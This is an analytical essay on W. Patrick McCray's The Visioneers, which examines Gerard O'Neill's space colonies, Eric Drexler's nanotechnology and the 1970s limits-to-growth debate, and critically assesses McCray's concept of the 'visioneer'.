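# W. Patrick McCray's The Visioneers: its argument, structure and concept of visioneering

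## The book and the 1970s argument over limits to growth

*The Visioneers* is a history of two American campaigns for technologies that did not yet exist. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill wanted people to live and work in large rotating colonies in free space. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who was at first a follower of O'Neill, wanted molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of goods by machines that place molecules with near-atomic precision. The historian W. Patrick McCray argues that both men were responding to a belief that took hold in the 1970s that finite resources, pollution and a growing population must soon restrict economic and technological growth. He calls them visioneers, people who combine a vision of a transformed society with engineering studies and public promotion, and argues that such people matter to innovation even when the future they promised does not arrive.

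McCray teaches at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He researched the book using private papers and interviews with participants, with National Science Foundation funding through a university centre that studies nanotechnology in society. Princeton University Press published it at the end of 2012, with a copyright date of 2013. It won the American Astronautical Society's 2012 Emme Award for Astronautical Literature and the History of Science Society's 2014 Watson Davis and Helen Miles Davis Prize. The Davis Prize goes to books that help undergraduates or the public understand the history of science, according to UC Santa Barbara's *A Visionary Accomplishment* (2014).

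The book has an introduction and eight chapters. It begins with the argument over limits to growth and O'Neill's answer to it. A chapter on *Omni*, a glossy science magazine of the period, links the space enthusiasts to the nanotechnologists. McCray then covers Drexler's rise and his exclusion from the field he had popularised, and the last chapter assesses what visioneers contribute to innovation. In *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, Turney (2013) found the material on O'Neill stronger than the material on Drexler, partly because Drexler's story was recent and unfinished.

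### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a famous statement of the belief in limits, reported the results of a computer study for the Club of Rome. The club was an informal association of businessmen, scientists and officials that grew out of a meeting the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei called in 1968. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed the club a prototype model of the world in 1970. A team led by Dennis Meadows then built a fuller model with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. The book went through five printings in 1972 and eventually sold millions of copies.

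The model tracks population, food production, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for building factories, so population and industry both tend to grow exponentially. Other effects limit this growth. Industry uses up resources, and as reserves shrink, mining needs more capital for the same yield, which leaves less to replace worn-out equipment. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests, and less food per person leads to more deaths. Several of these effects are delayed, so population and industry can outgrow what the planet can support before anything slows them.

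Meadows and colleagues concluded that if the trends of 1972 continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. They thought people could avoid this by choosing a stable economy that met everyone's basic needs, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances would be.

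The argument in *The Limits to Growth* depends on growth in consumption, as its chromium example shows. Known reserves were about 775 million tons, enough to last 420 years if mines kept extracting 1.85 million tons a year. But consumption was growing by 2.6 per cent a year. If a stock would last *s* years at today's rate, and use grows at an annual rate *r*, the stock runs out after ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. With *r* = 0.026 and *s* = 420, that is 95 years. If prospectors found enough chromium to make the reserves five times as large, *s* would rise to 2,100, but the lifetime would rise only to 154 years. A further fivefold increase, to twenty-five times the original stock, would add only about sixty years more, because by then the world would be using so much chromium each year.

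Scientists and economists attacked the study's method from the start, as McCray acknowledges in *California Dreamin'*, a 2012 essay separate from the book. The most durable complaint is that the 1972 models made too little allowance for new technology, which relieves scarcity at least in the near term. Mody (2013) considers much of the criticism justified for this reason in *Limits be damned*, a review of McCray's book for *Nature*. In the discussion below his own review, *New Dawn Fades?* on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones added that exponential population growth had ended in the late 1960s and that the supply of resources does respond to prices, up to a point.

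Neither of Jones's points refutes the argument. One of the computer runs in *The Limits to Growth* sets births equal to deaths from 1975 onwards, and industry still collapses, because output per head keeps rising until resources run out. The team also took some account of prices. Its separate, more detailed model of a resource like chromium allowed for rising prices, better mining and a switch to other metals. That model gave the resource a lifetime of 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only twenty. The world model's real weakness was that it treated all minerals and fuels as one generalised, finite stock. Anyone who could point to a source of energy or materials outside that stock therefore had at least the beginnings of an answer.

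Meadows and colleagues called their model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished" and said it did not make exact forecasts. Mody objects that McCray nonetheless describes *The Limits to Growth* as "refuted" by experts, while treating equally damaging arguments against O'Neill and Drexler as one side of a dispute. The objection seems fair, because the central claim of *The Limits to Growth* was about what would happen if growth continued, and a fault in how the model treats technology weakens that claim without refuting it.

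### Three responses and a day in Los Angeles

McCray distinguishes three responses to the idea of limits. Some people heard a call for restraint. Jerry Brown, who became governor of California in 1975, urged restraint at his inauguration, and a year later told the state assembly, "We are entering an era of limits." Others feared losing their freedom and the expectation that life would keep improving. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave them some cause for alarm. Reason's *Premature Prophets* quotes his proposal to "reexamine our individual freedoms to see which ones are defensible". A small number of technically trained people saw limits as an engineering problem. If the Earth's resources were finite, they would find more room, energy and material elsewhere, or learn to use matter far better.

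The book opens with an event where these attitudes met. On 11 August 1977, while *Star Wars* was filling cinemas, Brown held a "Space Day" at the Museum of Science and Industry in Los Angeles. *Calling Governor Moonbeam?* (McCray, 2013) recounts that about 1,100 guests from aerospace and science attended, and that the motto behind the podium read "An Era of Possibilities". O'Neill spoke, and a working model of his mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult for throwing lunar material into space, stood beside the podium. Brown, until then the best-known politician of restraint in America, said space colonies were "not a question of whether - only when and how". Outside, laid-off workers held signs reading "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space".

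Brown had ordinary political reasons for the change. The aerospace industry co-sponsored the event, and California firms took 51 per cent of NASA's procurement that year, against 8 per cent for Alabama in second place, according to Stewart Brand's account, which survives as the National Space Society's *Jerry Brown*. But Brown still argued for restraint. In a magazine piece, Brown (1979) granted that critics had discredited some of the assumptions behind *The Limits to Growth*, but maintained that "the basic question still remains" and that people must respect limits. He also shared the fear of lost freedom, and worried about the closing of the frontier. He thought that without unexplored territory as a "safety valve", people would turn in upon themselves and endanger democracy, and he took his remedy from the engineers.

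The protesters fit less easily into McCray's scheme. Their signs were about who would get the work and the money now, not whether growth could continue. Brown had a partial answer, that new wealth from space would make it possible to redistribute more to the poor, but it depended on factories that did not yet exist.

### Who the enthusiasts were

McCray calls the attitude behind the engineers' response "technological enthusiasm", meaning confidence that technology is beneficial and can solve economic and social problems. In *California Dreamin'*, he observes that enthusiasts wanted to know whether a thing was possible and rarely worried about whether it was needed or would be profitable. His material belongs with newer work that complicates historians' earlier tendency to see the early 1970s as a time of plain revolt against technology, led by the counterculture.

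Brand is the best example. He had published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook of tools for people who wanted to live outside mainstream institutions, and his Point Foundation helped pay for O'Neill's first conference in 1974. The psychologist and LSD advocate Timothy Leary also took up space migration, which annoyed O'Neill. Other supporters strongly disliked government. Drexler read the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick as an undergraduate, and came to think that material abundance could ease the quarrel between libertarians and socialists. Turney describes the typical supporter as a libertarian technophile with an environmentalist streak.

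These people all wanted to live in small communities that ran their own affairs, and O'Neill offered them that. In *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974), the *Physics Today* article that first brought his plans to a large scientific readership, he predicted that colonies would encourage self-sufficiency, small units of government and cultural diversity. By 1979 he was talking about settlers who would stop paying taxes on Earth.

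The *Reason* reviewer complains that McCray never points out how much more restricted life in an early colony would be than anything the Club of Rome wanted to impose on Earth. O'Neill's own words support the complaint. On the night after Space Day, he told Brand and a fellow interviewer, Jane McClure, that for isolated crews "a dictatorship is what works", although the captain must answer for his conduct afterwards. He said the first hundred or so people in space would probably live under a chain of command like that of an Antarctic base. He expected freedom to come later, with larger colonies and cheap travel between them.

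Part of the counterculture opposed space colonies. The writers Lewis Mumford and Wendell Berry criticized O'Neill, Brand and Brown for promoting huge projects that would benefit the military and its contractors. Brand published the argument in his 1977 book *Space Colonies*. Its opening pages show a picture of a colony opposite an old photograph of a Native American couple. In the caption, the man wishes the departing colonists good luck, and the woman says "Good riddance!"

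### Did the report produce the visioneers?

In Mody's summary of the book, *The Limits to Growth* "goaded" O'Neill and Drexler into planning a future without limits. This fits poorly with O'Neill's chronology, because he asked a seminar of ten or twelve students whether a technological civilisation should expand in space in 1969, and the Club of Rome did not present the report until March 1972. When McClure asked him in 1977 where the idea came from, he talked about the Apollo landing, the tedium of textbook physics problems, and habits of thought from fifteen years in high-energy physics, but did not mention limits. In his 1974 article he wrote that the calculations began "almost as a joke", and he cited the MIT study only once, in a reference for a remark about zero population growth.

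Two years after the conversation with McClure, O'Neill gave a different account. When Monte Davis asked him in an *Omni* interview, *Gerard K. O'Neill on Space Colonies*, why he had started to advocate colonies, he named the Club of Rome. He said he had felt "dismay and shock" at its conclusion that people and their descendants must accept a more regulated life with fewer options. The two answers are compatible, since McClure asked about the idea and Davis about the campaign. A classroom exercise from 1969 could well have become a cause after 1972. Even so, by 1979 O'Neill had spent five years speaking to audiences who knew the report, and he may easily have come to remember it as the start of everything.

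The 1974 article is better evidence because it is closer to the events. O'Neill listed problems that colonies could solve, including pollution, energy and living space for a growing population, and promised to solve them "without recourse to repression", which reads like a reply to someone. He also accepted his opponents' mathematics. He estimated that if the population kept growing at the rate of the time, 1.98 per cent a year, the material of the entire asteroid belt would last 500 years, and the moons of the outer planets would then provide another 500. This is the same calculation as the one for chromium, with a much larger reserve. The limit was now much further off, and O'Neill hoped that population growth would slow before anyone reached it.

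McCray's claim is easier to defend if "limits" means the mood of the late 1960s as well as the report. Hardin's essay on the overuse of shared resources had already appeared, an oil spill had fouled the coast at Santa Barbara in 1969, and O'Neill, as McCray relates in *California Dreamin'*, wanted his students to work on problems related to the environment. But the influence of a mood is much harder to test than that of a book with a publication date. Drexler's case is simpler because he applied to MIT in 1973, after the report came out, saying he wanted to study space colonies. The report could therefore have influenced him.

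The movement certainly used the report as a foil. *Colonies in Space*, a popular book that the National Space Society keeps online, attributes the report's success less to "the cogency of its argument" than to clever publicity. The evidence best fits a modest version of McCray's thesis, in which *The Limits to Growth* gave O'Neill a reason to campaign and a target his audiences already knew, but did not give him the idea itself.

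### The charge about climate change

Mody's most serious objection is that some visioneering ideas have contributed to inaction on climate change by promising an "impossibly easy, sacrifice-free, small-government path" and drawing attention away from remedies that need less technology and more political effort. Jones also sees echoes of the 1970s quarrel in the techno-optimists who still play down the danger of climate change.

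Mody's charge is only partly right about O'Neill's own programme. O'Neill wanted to move polluting industry off the planet and replace fossil fuel with solar power from satellites. His plan was not small-government either. He estimated that the first colony would cost about $31 billion in 1972 dollars, close to the cost of Apollo, and told Brand that the state would have to pay until the technical risk had fallen almost to zero. Visioneers were also not alone in hoping for a technical remedy. Meadows and colleagues expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to stop rising if nuclear power someday replaced fossil fuels. Mody, in a short review, names no policy that space colonies or nanotechnology delayed, so the causal part of his charge remains unproven.

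Davis put a similar complaint to O'Neill, that colonies were a "cop-out" from problems on Earth. O'Neill replied that any problem becomes harder to solve when people restrict the answers they will consider. That justifies studying colonies but not relying on them, and O'Neill gave dates that encouraged people to rely on them. In 1977 he described a programme that would bring the first solar power satellite into service in 1991. A government that believed him could have put off slower and more painful measures for fourteen years and still had no satellite.

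## What McCray means by a visioneer

O'Neill estimated the cost of a space colony, raised money to study it and promoted it on television. McCray thought English had no good word for someone who did all of this. "Futurist" was too broad, according to Technology Liberation Front's notes to a podcast interview, *W. Patrick McCray* (2013). So McCray combined "visionary" and "engineer". He used the word in *California Dreamin'* before *The Visioneers* was published, and defined it more fully in the book.

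*Visioneering Socio-Technical Innovations* (Sand and Schneider, 2017) quotes McCray's definition of visioneering. A visioneer develops "a broad and comprehensive vision" of how technology might radically change the future, does research and engineering to advance it, and campaigns for it among policy makers and the general public in the hope of attention "and perhaps even realization". McCray adds that visioneers try to build both "technical and social foundations" for the future they have in mind.

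### Vision, engineering and promotion

A visioneer's vision has to be of society as a whole. In a summary of the book for the blog The Page 99 Test, McCray rules out people who are "simply imagining a faster airplane or a new electronic gadget". An engineer who improves an existing product is not imagining a different society, though the work may change more lives than O'Neill's did.

McCray also places the future a visioneer designs at a middle distance, which he described to Cooper (2013) in *Interstellar Visioneers* as "not two to three years out, but also not 200-300 years". O'Neill and Drexler expected to take part in the futures they designed, and Drexler wrote as a young man, "I probably won't die on this planet." McCray's definition does not include this time limit, and he seems to have generalised it from these two main cases. Cooper, who edits a journal for people interested in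 interstellar travel, wonders whether a goal that distant needs "a different breed of visioneer".

Visioneers do engineering, which separates them from armchair futurists. By 1970, when Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* became a bestseller, people could make a living predicting the future, and McCray remarks that people sought out celebrity futurologists for their "glib advice". Engineering also separates visioneers from science fiction writers, who can describe a space colony vividly without working out whether its hull would hold. In an undated op-ed, McCray writes that visioneers take speculative ideas "out of the hands of sci-fi writers" and give them a firmer basis. The things they can produce, he writes, include prototypes, models, patents and computer simulations.

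Being an eminent scientist does not make someone a visioneer. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk about technologies on a nearly atomic scale, and enthusiasts later treated the talk as the founding text of nanotechnology. But McCray notes that Feynman never did any research in the field, so by McCray's definition he would not be a visioneer.

But the engineering does not have to succeed. McCray borrows Drexler's phrase "exploratory engineering" for the design of things that cannot be built with present tools. He also counts Ted Nelson as a visioneer. Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in 1965 and spent years on Xanadu, a planned universal network of linked documents. *Wired* magazine called Xanadu the "longest running vaporware project in the history of computing". Vaporware is software that its makers announce but never deliver. Because success is not required, it is hard to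 decide who meets McCray's standard. Other people can check an exploratory design against known physics, but they cannot test it, and McCray does not say how much calculation a speculation needs to count as engineering.

A visioneer must promote the vision, so a researcher who works on a radical technology and tells only colleagues doesn't qualify. Besides publicising their ideas, visioneers have to gather supporters and patrons, which McCray calls "another form of engineering". In *California Dreamin'* he uses an idea from medieval history, the "textual community", to explain how such groups held together. A textual community rallies around authoritative writings and the people who interpret them. The technological enthusiasts had such a canon and built on it in newsletters, articles and, later, e-mail. In Cooper's reading, the visioneer both promotes and protects the vision and the community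 around it. McCray told him that visioneers also cause people to organise against their ideas, and that one of the main uses of visioneers is the resulting debate about what society wants from technology.

McCray says that visioneers see their technologies as "necessary and even inevitable", yet they campaign for them, which nobody would need to do if the technologies were bound to arrive. Sand and Schneider find the same contradiction in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who writes of the "inexorable emergence" of intelligent machines but elsewhere of a certain freedom in their design. Perhaps the talk of inevitability is itself promotion, since investors who believe that a technology is coming anyway have a reason to invest early.

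### Brand, von Braun, Kurzweil and Musk

McCray does not count Stewart Brand as a visioneer, although few people did more to publicise space colonies. Brand had a broad view of how technology could change society and promoted it through his magazine and books. He tried to stay neutral about colonies in public, but McCray quotes a diary entry Brand wrote after seeing the first space shuttle: "get with the program or stick to your spinning wheel". However, Brand did no engineering. McCray explicitly excludes Timothy Leary for this reason, writing in his summary of the book that Leary "did no design or technical work". Leary also had a vision, SMI²LE (space migration, intelligence increase and life extension), which he promoted in lectures, radio shows and comic books.

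These exclusions show that McCray calls community-building engineering only as a figure of speech. Brand was extremely good at bringing people together, and he would qualify as a visioneer if that counted as engineering.

McCray gives three examples of visioneers from before O'Neill's time: Nikola Tesla, for his work on the wireless transmission of electricity in the 1890s; Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer who later worked for NASA, in the 1930s; and Douglas Engelbart, for his work on how people use computers in the 1960s. Von Braun meets every part of the definition over his career, but not clearly in the 1930s. He had a vision of human spaceflight and built rockets, but in that decade he was working in secret for the German army, and his audience consisted of officers who could fund his work. The appearances on Walt Disney's television programme that McCray credits with building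 public interest in space exploration came in the 1950s.

McCray also records that enslaved labourers built von Braun's V-2 missile. This has no bearing on whether von Braun was a visioneer, because the definition covers what a person imagines, designs and promotes, not who pays for the work or suffers from it. "Visioneer" should then be a neutral word, like "general" or "financier", but McCray does not always use it that way. In his op-ed he writes, "We want and need people to come forward with big ideas", then recommends visioneers for the role.

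McCray calls Kurzweil "an excellent example of a visioneer". Kurzweil has a comprehensive vision. He predicts a "technological singularity", in which machines and people become more alike, with billions of microscopic robots in people's bodies and brains. He has promoted this idea in books and before Congress, and in 2009 he and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, announced a Singularity University for students and executives. He is also a successful inventor, whose devices include a machine that reads print aloud.

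McCray's definition calls for research "to advance this vision", but he describes Kurzweil's inventions as "mainstream" work done in addition to his promotion of the singularity. The two are somewhat connected, because a reading machine has to recognise letters, which is a small step towards machines that can do what people do. But the connection is much looser than the one between O'Neill's mass driver and his colonies, which needed a way to get material off the Moon. It is doubtful that Kurzweil meets the definition if the engineering has to serve the vision, though he easily does if any serious engineering counts.

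On his 2013 book tour, people most often asked McCray who the visioneers of the day were, and he always answered "Elon Musk". He also told UC Santa Barbara that Musk was "a progeny of O'Neill in some ways". McCray (2015) returned to the question in *Elon Musk, Visioneer?*, a blog post he wrote when a biography of Musk came out. He thought Musk qualified on vision, since Musk wants people to settle Mars and has said he would like to die there. He thought Musk also qualified on promotion, as a celebrity whom McCray calls the living model for the film hero Iron Man.

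McCray's case for Musk as an engineer is weaker. In the post he redefines a visioneer as someone with an expansive view of the future, an eagerness to bring it to a wider audience, and "technical chops", usually backed by a degree in science or engineering. The evidence he gives in his op-ed for Musk's technical ability is a physics degree. This is a lower standard than the book's, which was based on what people did rather than what they had studied. Feynman, who had better qualifications in physics than Musk, would not meet the book's definition.

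McCray could have made a stronger argument from Musk's companies. SpaceX builds rockets that a Mars settlement would need, and it has far more resources than O'Neill or Drexler ever had. But many people design those rockets, and McCray does not identify which engineering was Musk's own. He defines visioneers as individuals who do their own technical work, so Musk fits only if the head of a firm can take credit for its engineers' work.

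### Who gets left out

Mody objects that McCray reserves the term "visioneer" for people who promise a limitless future. Technical experts who popularised a future of scarcity "apparently do not count", Mody writes, naming Jay Forrester, whose prototype world model led to *The Limits to Growth*, and the biologist Barry Commoner.

The definition requires that technology bring the change about and that the visioneer work to advance it, but it does not require a limitless future. This wording excludes Forrester. He did technical work and took the results to influential people, but he wanted to prevent the collapse in his model, and his remedy was restraint, not a new machine. Commoner is a closer case. He blamed much pollution on the technologies that industry had adopted since the Second World War, and he wanted to replace them with cleaner ones, including solar power. He envisioned a society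 changed by technology but still living within limits. If the definition excludes him, it is because he was a campaigning biologist who did not design the new equipment.

By the same reasoning, an engineer who designed small-scale tools for a frugal society, and campaigned for that society, would be a visioneer. The "appropriate technology" movement of the 1970s wanted such tools, but McCray includes it in *California Dreamin'* only as a source of opposition to space colonies. So Mody is right about the choice of cases. He is also right about McCray's looser descriptions, because McCray's summary of the book describes people with a vision of an "expansive future", which would exclude such an engineer. But McCray is not consistent about this. He told Cooper that he saw the visioneers' kind of debate in arguments about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which interests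 many people because they accept that the atmosphere cannot absorb unlimited carbon dioxide.

McCray himself has raised another problem of selection. Audiences on his tour asked where the women and people of colour were in his story, a question he found uncomfortable. He answered that there were few of them because of larger failures in society, and he admits that this never satisfied anyone. He observes that O'Neill, Drexler and Musk are all white men with degrees from elite "Ivy League" universities (he uses the term loosely, since Drexler studied at MIT), and asks whom the same system of education and encouragement had left out.

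McCray's choice of cases may be part of the answer. Christine Peterson helped found the Foresight Institute, the organisation that promoted Drexler's ideas, and led its efforts to win support outside Silicon Valley. McCray says she had an MIT degree in chemical engineering and, like O'Neill and Drexler, testified before Congress. If a physics degree is enough for Musk, a chemical engineering degree should probably be enough for Peterson. She might not meet a stricter standard that required original design work, but McCray would then have to apply that standard to Musk as well.

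More generally, Turney is not convinced that the visioneer is a new kind of actor. "The category is fuzzy", he writes. O'Neill and Drexler had different careers, and Engelbart's was different again, because almost all of his ideas are now in everyday use. Turney finds it easy, "perhaps too easy", to think of other candidates, since technical progress needs visionaries, obsessives and many people doing routine research.

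McCray can answer part of this. He traces visioneers back at least to Tesla and claims only that historians lacked a word for them, not that they are historically new. Engelbart's success does not disqualify him either, because the definition allows for "realization". Many useful categories also have vague edges, such as "entrepreneur", since nobody can say exactly how much risk makes a shopkeeper one.

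The vague definition is a bigger problem when McCray argues that visioneers as a group matter to innovation, because it lets him strengthen the argument by adding people who succeeded. Engelbart and Musk make visioneers look far more effective than O'Neill and Drexler do alone, and Musk qualifies under the looser test. McCray would need to decide who counts as a visioneer before assessing their results, and he has not done so.

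### Visioneering as a collective activity

Other scholars soon took up the word. Cabrera Trujillo (2014), in *Visioneering and the Role of Active Engagement and Assessment*, applied it to enthusiasts who go beyond having visions and take part in "a diverse set of activities" to shape the future they want. This use is looser than McCray's because those activities need not include engineering.

Sand and Schneider went much further. Their main example is Kurzweil's 1999 book about artificial intelligence, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They thought its arguments were poor and many of its predictions wrong, although they wrote in 2017, before much of the recent progress in AI. They were interested in the attention the book received. Prominent philosophers wrote replies, and one, Colin McGinn, asked whether the idea of machines taking over the world was a "clever marketing ploy" for an industry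 in need of investment. Sand and Schneider therefore treated the book as a tool that Kurzweil used to promote his research and companies. They added that other firms, private investors and enthusiasts, some with close ties to political institutions, backed him.

If so many people helped, there is little reason to credit the visioneering to Kurzweil alone. Sand and Schneider therefore want scholars to study visioneering as a social activity in which politicians, journalists, managers, ministries, newspapers and funding programmes may all take part. They don't think it has to involve a new technology. They also count as visioneering the transition town movement, which promotes local changes in energy use, and the Democracy in Europe Movement 2025, a campaign for new democratic institutions. They acknowledge that this goes beyond what McCray had in mind.

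The best argument for the change comes from "Industry 4.0", a German plan for digitally networked factories. Sabine Pfeiffer, in an article that Sand and Schneider introduce, traces the plan to the economic crisis of 2009 and to a strategy that powerful business and political networks pursued, although a popular story credits three engineers with the idea. A historian looking for individual visioneers could easily have stopped at the three engineers. Local environmental groups first promoted Germany's energy transition, but the name now covers a policy that the government largely directs, so a study of the founders' intentions would not explain the result there either.

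Sand and Schneider also distinguish visioneering from "sociotechnical imaginaries", a concept that Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, developed with colleagues. Jasanoff defines these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which rest on a shared understanding of the social order that science and technology can bring about. She wanted to explain why the same technology succeeds in one country and fails in another when the countries' resources and economies don't explain the difference.

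An imaginary is therefore something a community or nation already shares, while visioneering is the work of trying to get a vision adopted. Jasanoff allows that an imaginary can begin as one person's "vanguard vision", a term she takes from Stephen Hilgartner. Sand and Schneider give the example of aviation, in which the eccentric hopes of a few pioneers grew into a general desire to cross oceans by air. Most vanguard visions never become imaginaries. The pro-space groups that O'Neill's campaign helped to inspire claimed some 40,000 members in 1980 and, by McCray's account, three times as many two years later. But the United States did not adopt space colonies as a national aim, so in Jasanoff's terms O'Neill's idea remained a vanguard vision. Visioneering can also spread fear. Drexler's idea of self-copying machines gave rise to the "grey goo" scenario, in which the machines multiply out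 of control. Sand and Schneider say this scenario almost turned the public against the technology.

The collective version makes it easier to ask who has the power to shape the future. McCray observes that "Not all futures are created equal", but he studies people who already had good educations and contacts. Sand and Schneider point to an Austrian project in which groups of citizens described the futures they wanted to see in thirty or forty years, and researchers used the results to advise policy makers. Such groups might have included some of the people McCray's audiences found missing from his book.

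According to Sand and Schneider, Cabrera Trujillo argued that visioneers may have a special moral responsibility for their influence on research, policy and social values. But it is harder to hold anyone responsible in a large network, where nobody can easily work out which effects came from whom. Sand and Schneider do not want to give up individual responsibility altogether, and suggest looking at the character of the people who promote a vision, including their creativity and eagerness. That seems a poor replacement for asking whether O'Neill's estimates were honest or Drexler's chemistry was sound, questions that follow naturally from McCray's focus on technical work.

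The broader concept would also answer Mody, since the Club of Rome promoted a vision of the future through a network of scientists, officials and publicists. But it makes Turney's problem much worse, because Leary and Brand would both qualify, and so would most political campaigns. Sand and Schneider allow for visioneering that tries to keep the present as it is, and they count advertising agencies as possible participants. A firm that advertises a slightly faster aeroplane as the future of travel might then be visioneering, although McCray introduced the word partly to exclude people who imagined nothing more than that.

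## How O'Neill and Drexler combined design with promotion

McCray's case for the importance of visioneers depends mainly on the careers of O'Neill and Drexler. O'Neill had done a good deal of calculation before the public heard of him. Drexler, who had already watched O'Neill campaign for his ideas, became famous before he had published most of his engineering work.

### O'Neill's case for free space

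O'Neill was an experimental physicist who wanted to go into space himself. Michaud (1986) writes in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the American space movement, that O'Neill was a finalist in NASA's 1967 astronaut selection and was crushed when NASA turned him down. Two years later O'Neill asked his Princeton seminar whether a planet's surface is the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He told Brand in 1975 that he did not know where the question had come from.

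O'Neill decided against settling other planets. They have limited land, the wrong gravity and mostly the wrong distance from the Sun, and settlers there would give up the constant sunlight of open space. He compared them to an animal that climbs out of a deep hole, finds grass and sunshine, and then crawls down another hole. Planets also make poor use of material, because it takes an enormous mass to hold down an atmosphere by gravity. A sealed shell can hold air with its walls and spin to give the people inside weight. The seminar's first estimates suggested that people could build more than a thousand times the Earth's land area this way.

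In the 1974 *Physics Today* article, O'Neill described a mature colony as a pair of cylinders, each 32 kilometres long and 3.2 kilometres in radius. Strips of land alternate with strips of window, and large mirrors outside reflect sunlight through the windows and move to create day and night. A single spinning cylinder would behave like a gyroscope and resist turning to follow the Sun. O'Neill eventually realised he could solve this by linking two cylinders that spin in opposite directions, so that their angular momentum cancels.

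A person standing on the inside of a rotating cylinder feels an acceleration *a* = *ω*²*r*, where *r* is the radius and *ω* is the rate of turning in radians per second. To match Earth's gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared at a radius of 3,200 metres, *ω* must be the square root of 9.8/3,200, or about 0.055, so a full turn takes 2π/*ω*, or about 114 seconds. Readers can check this without accepting O'Neill's other beliefs. The same formula gives a period of about twenty seconds for his first, much smaller colony, which had a radius of 100 metres, but it cannot predict whether people would feel sick there.

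O'Neill also checked whether the shell would hold. Its steel cables have to carry the air pressure, the soil and their own weight. Their weight accounts for a fraction *gρr*/*T* of the load, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *ρ* is the density of steel, *r* is the radius and *T* is the stress the steel can safely bear. He assumed 150,000 pounds per square inch for *T*, based on steels of the 1920s. At a radius of 3.2 kilometres, the fraction is about a quarter. At about 13 kilometres, the cables could support only their own weight, so his design was well within the limit for ordinary steel.

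After the engineering, O'Neill told readers that he was moving on to speculation. He imagined families touring in simple private spacecraft, and people flying by muscle power near the cylinder's axis, where they would weigh very little. But he did not always separate speculation from engineering. At the start of the article, his list of what the study indicated included a prediction about small governments and cultural diversity alongside the findings about land and materials, though no calculation in the article supports that prediction.

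### The mass driver and the $30 billion colony

The first colony would house 10,000 people and weigh about 500,000 tons. O'Neill planned to get 98 per cent of that material from the Moon. The Moon's escape speed is less than a quarter of the Earth's. Energy rises with the square of speed, so lifting a kilogram to the colony from the Moon takes less than 5 per cent of the energy needed to lift it from the Earth.

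O'Neill's mass driver was a machine for launching material from the Moon. Magnetic fields would hold a small bucket above a track and accelerate it to lunar escape speed, about 2.4 kilometres per second. The bucket would then release its nine-kilogram load as it slowed, and go back for another. At the acceleration O'Neill chose, about thirty times Earth's gravity, the track would be 10 kilometres long. The machine would launch one load a second. He assumed that it would run only a quarter of the time, because of the lunar night and breakdowns, and still expected it to move about 450,000 tons in six years. He called his discussion of lunar transport an "existence proof", meaning that at least one method could work, not that he had found the best one.

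O'Neill's estimate for the first colony was close to the cost of Apollo because he had aimed to match it. McCray compares the colony's estimated cost of about $30 billion with Apollo's roughly $25 billion, or $33 billion in the 1972 dollars O'Neill used. O'Neill warned that fitting a budget might force planners to make the colony smaller.

More than half of the estimate, $17.3 billion, was for carrying people and freight from Earth. O'Neill assumed a freight price of $425 a pound to the colony site, slightly more than the $190 to $400 that advisers from NASA and Princeton had suggested. All of these prices depended on the Space Shuttle's engines and on cheap reusable rockets. According to a biography on the encyclopedia site Knowledge (XXG), O'Neill's 1977 book put a Shuttle launch at $10 million, while a 1985 accounting put the full cost as high as $180 million, roughly a tenfold increase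 after inflation. At ten times his assumed prices, transport alone would have cost $173 billion.

His claim that the first colony could "pay for itself in one or two years" was also weaker than it sounds. The return he had in mind was mostly the money saved on building a second colony, because workers could make its parts in space instead of launching them from Earth. Taxpayers who did not want a second colony would gain nothing from that saving. In 1975 O'Neill suggested that colonists use lunar material to build the satellites that the engineer Peter Glaser had proposed, which would collect solar energy and beam it to Earth. This gave the colony something to sell to people on Earth, at a time when Americans were worried about energy.

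In the summer of 1975, NASA's Ames Research Center and Stanford University hosted a ten-week study of the idea. The participants found no insurmountable obstacle to living in space, but estimated the cost at $100 billion, over three times O'Neill's figure. NASA's involvement makes the study look like stronger support for O'Neill than it was. McCray describes the participants as enthusiasts, and O'Neill told Brand that the study was mainly an educational exercise for young faculty members, many of whom had arrived "knowing next to nothing about the whole subject".

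### From rejection slips to a movement

O'Neill had spent about four years trying to publish his ideas on space colonies. An editor at the *Atlantic* asked him many questions, then decided that each answer raised ten more. One reviewer for *Science* wrote, in O'Neill's recollection, "No one is thinking in this direction, and therefore it's got to be wrong." The other reviewer was his host at Hampshire College in Massachusetts, where O'Neill gave his first public lecture on colonies in 1972. After hearing the students' questions, the host admitted that he had recommended rejection but had changed his mind.

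O'Neill attracted press coverage partly by accident. The Point Foundation insisted on paying its $600 grant for his 1974 conference through Princeton, so the university's publicity office sent out a routine press release. Reporters came, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. O'Neill had not thought of inviting journalists, but he learned quickly and was soon testifying before Congress and appearing on television talk shows. In 1977 he published *The High Frontier*, a popular account of colony life that won Phi Beta Kappa's prize for the best science book of the year. That year he and the engineer Henry Kolm also led volunteers at MIT who built the first working model of a mass driver.

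O'Neill also founded the Space Studies Institute in 1977 to direct private donations to research on space settlement and manufacturing. His admirers already had their own organisation, the L5 Society, which Keith and Carolyn Henson, a couple from Tucson, Arizona, had set up in 1975. L5 is a point on the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay in a stable position relative to the Earth and Moon. According to Citizendium's *L5 Society*, the society announced in its first newsletter that its long-term goal was to "disband the Society in a mass meeting at L5".

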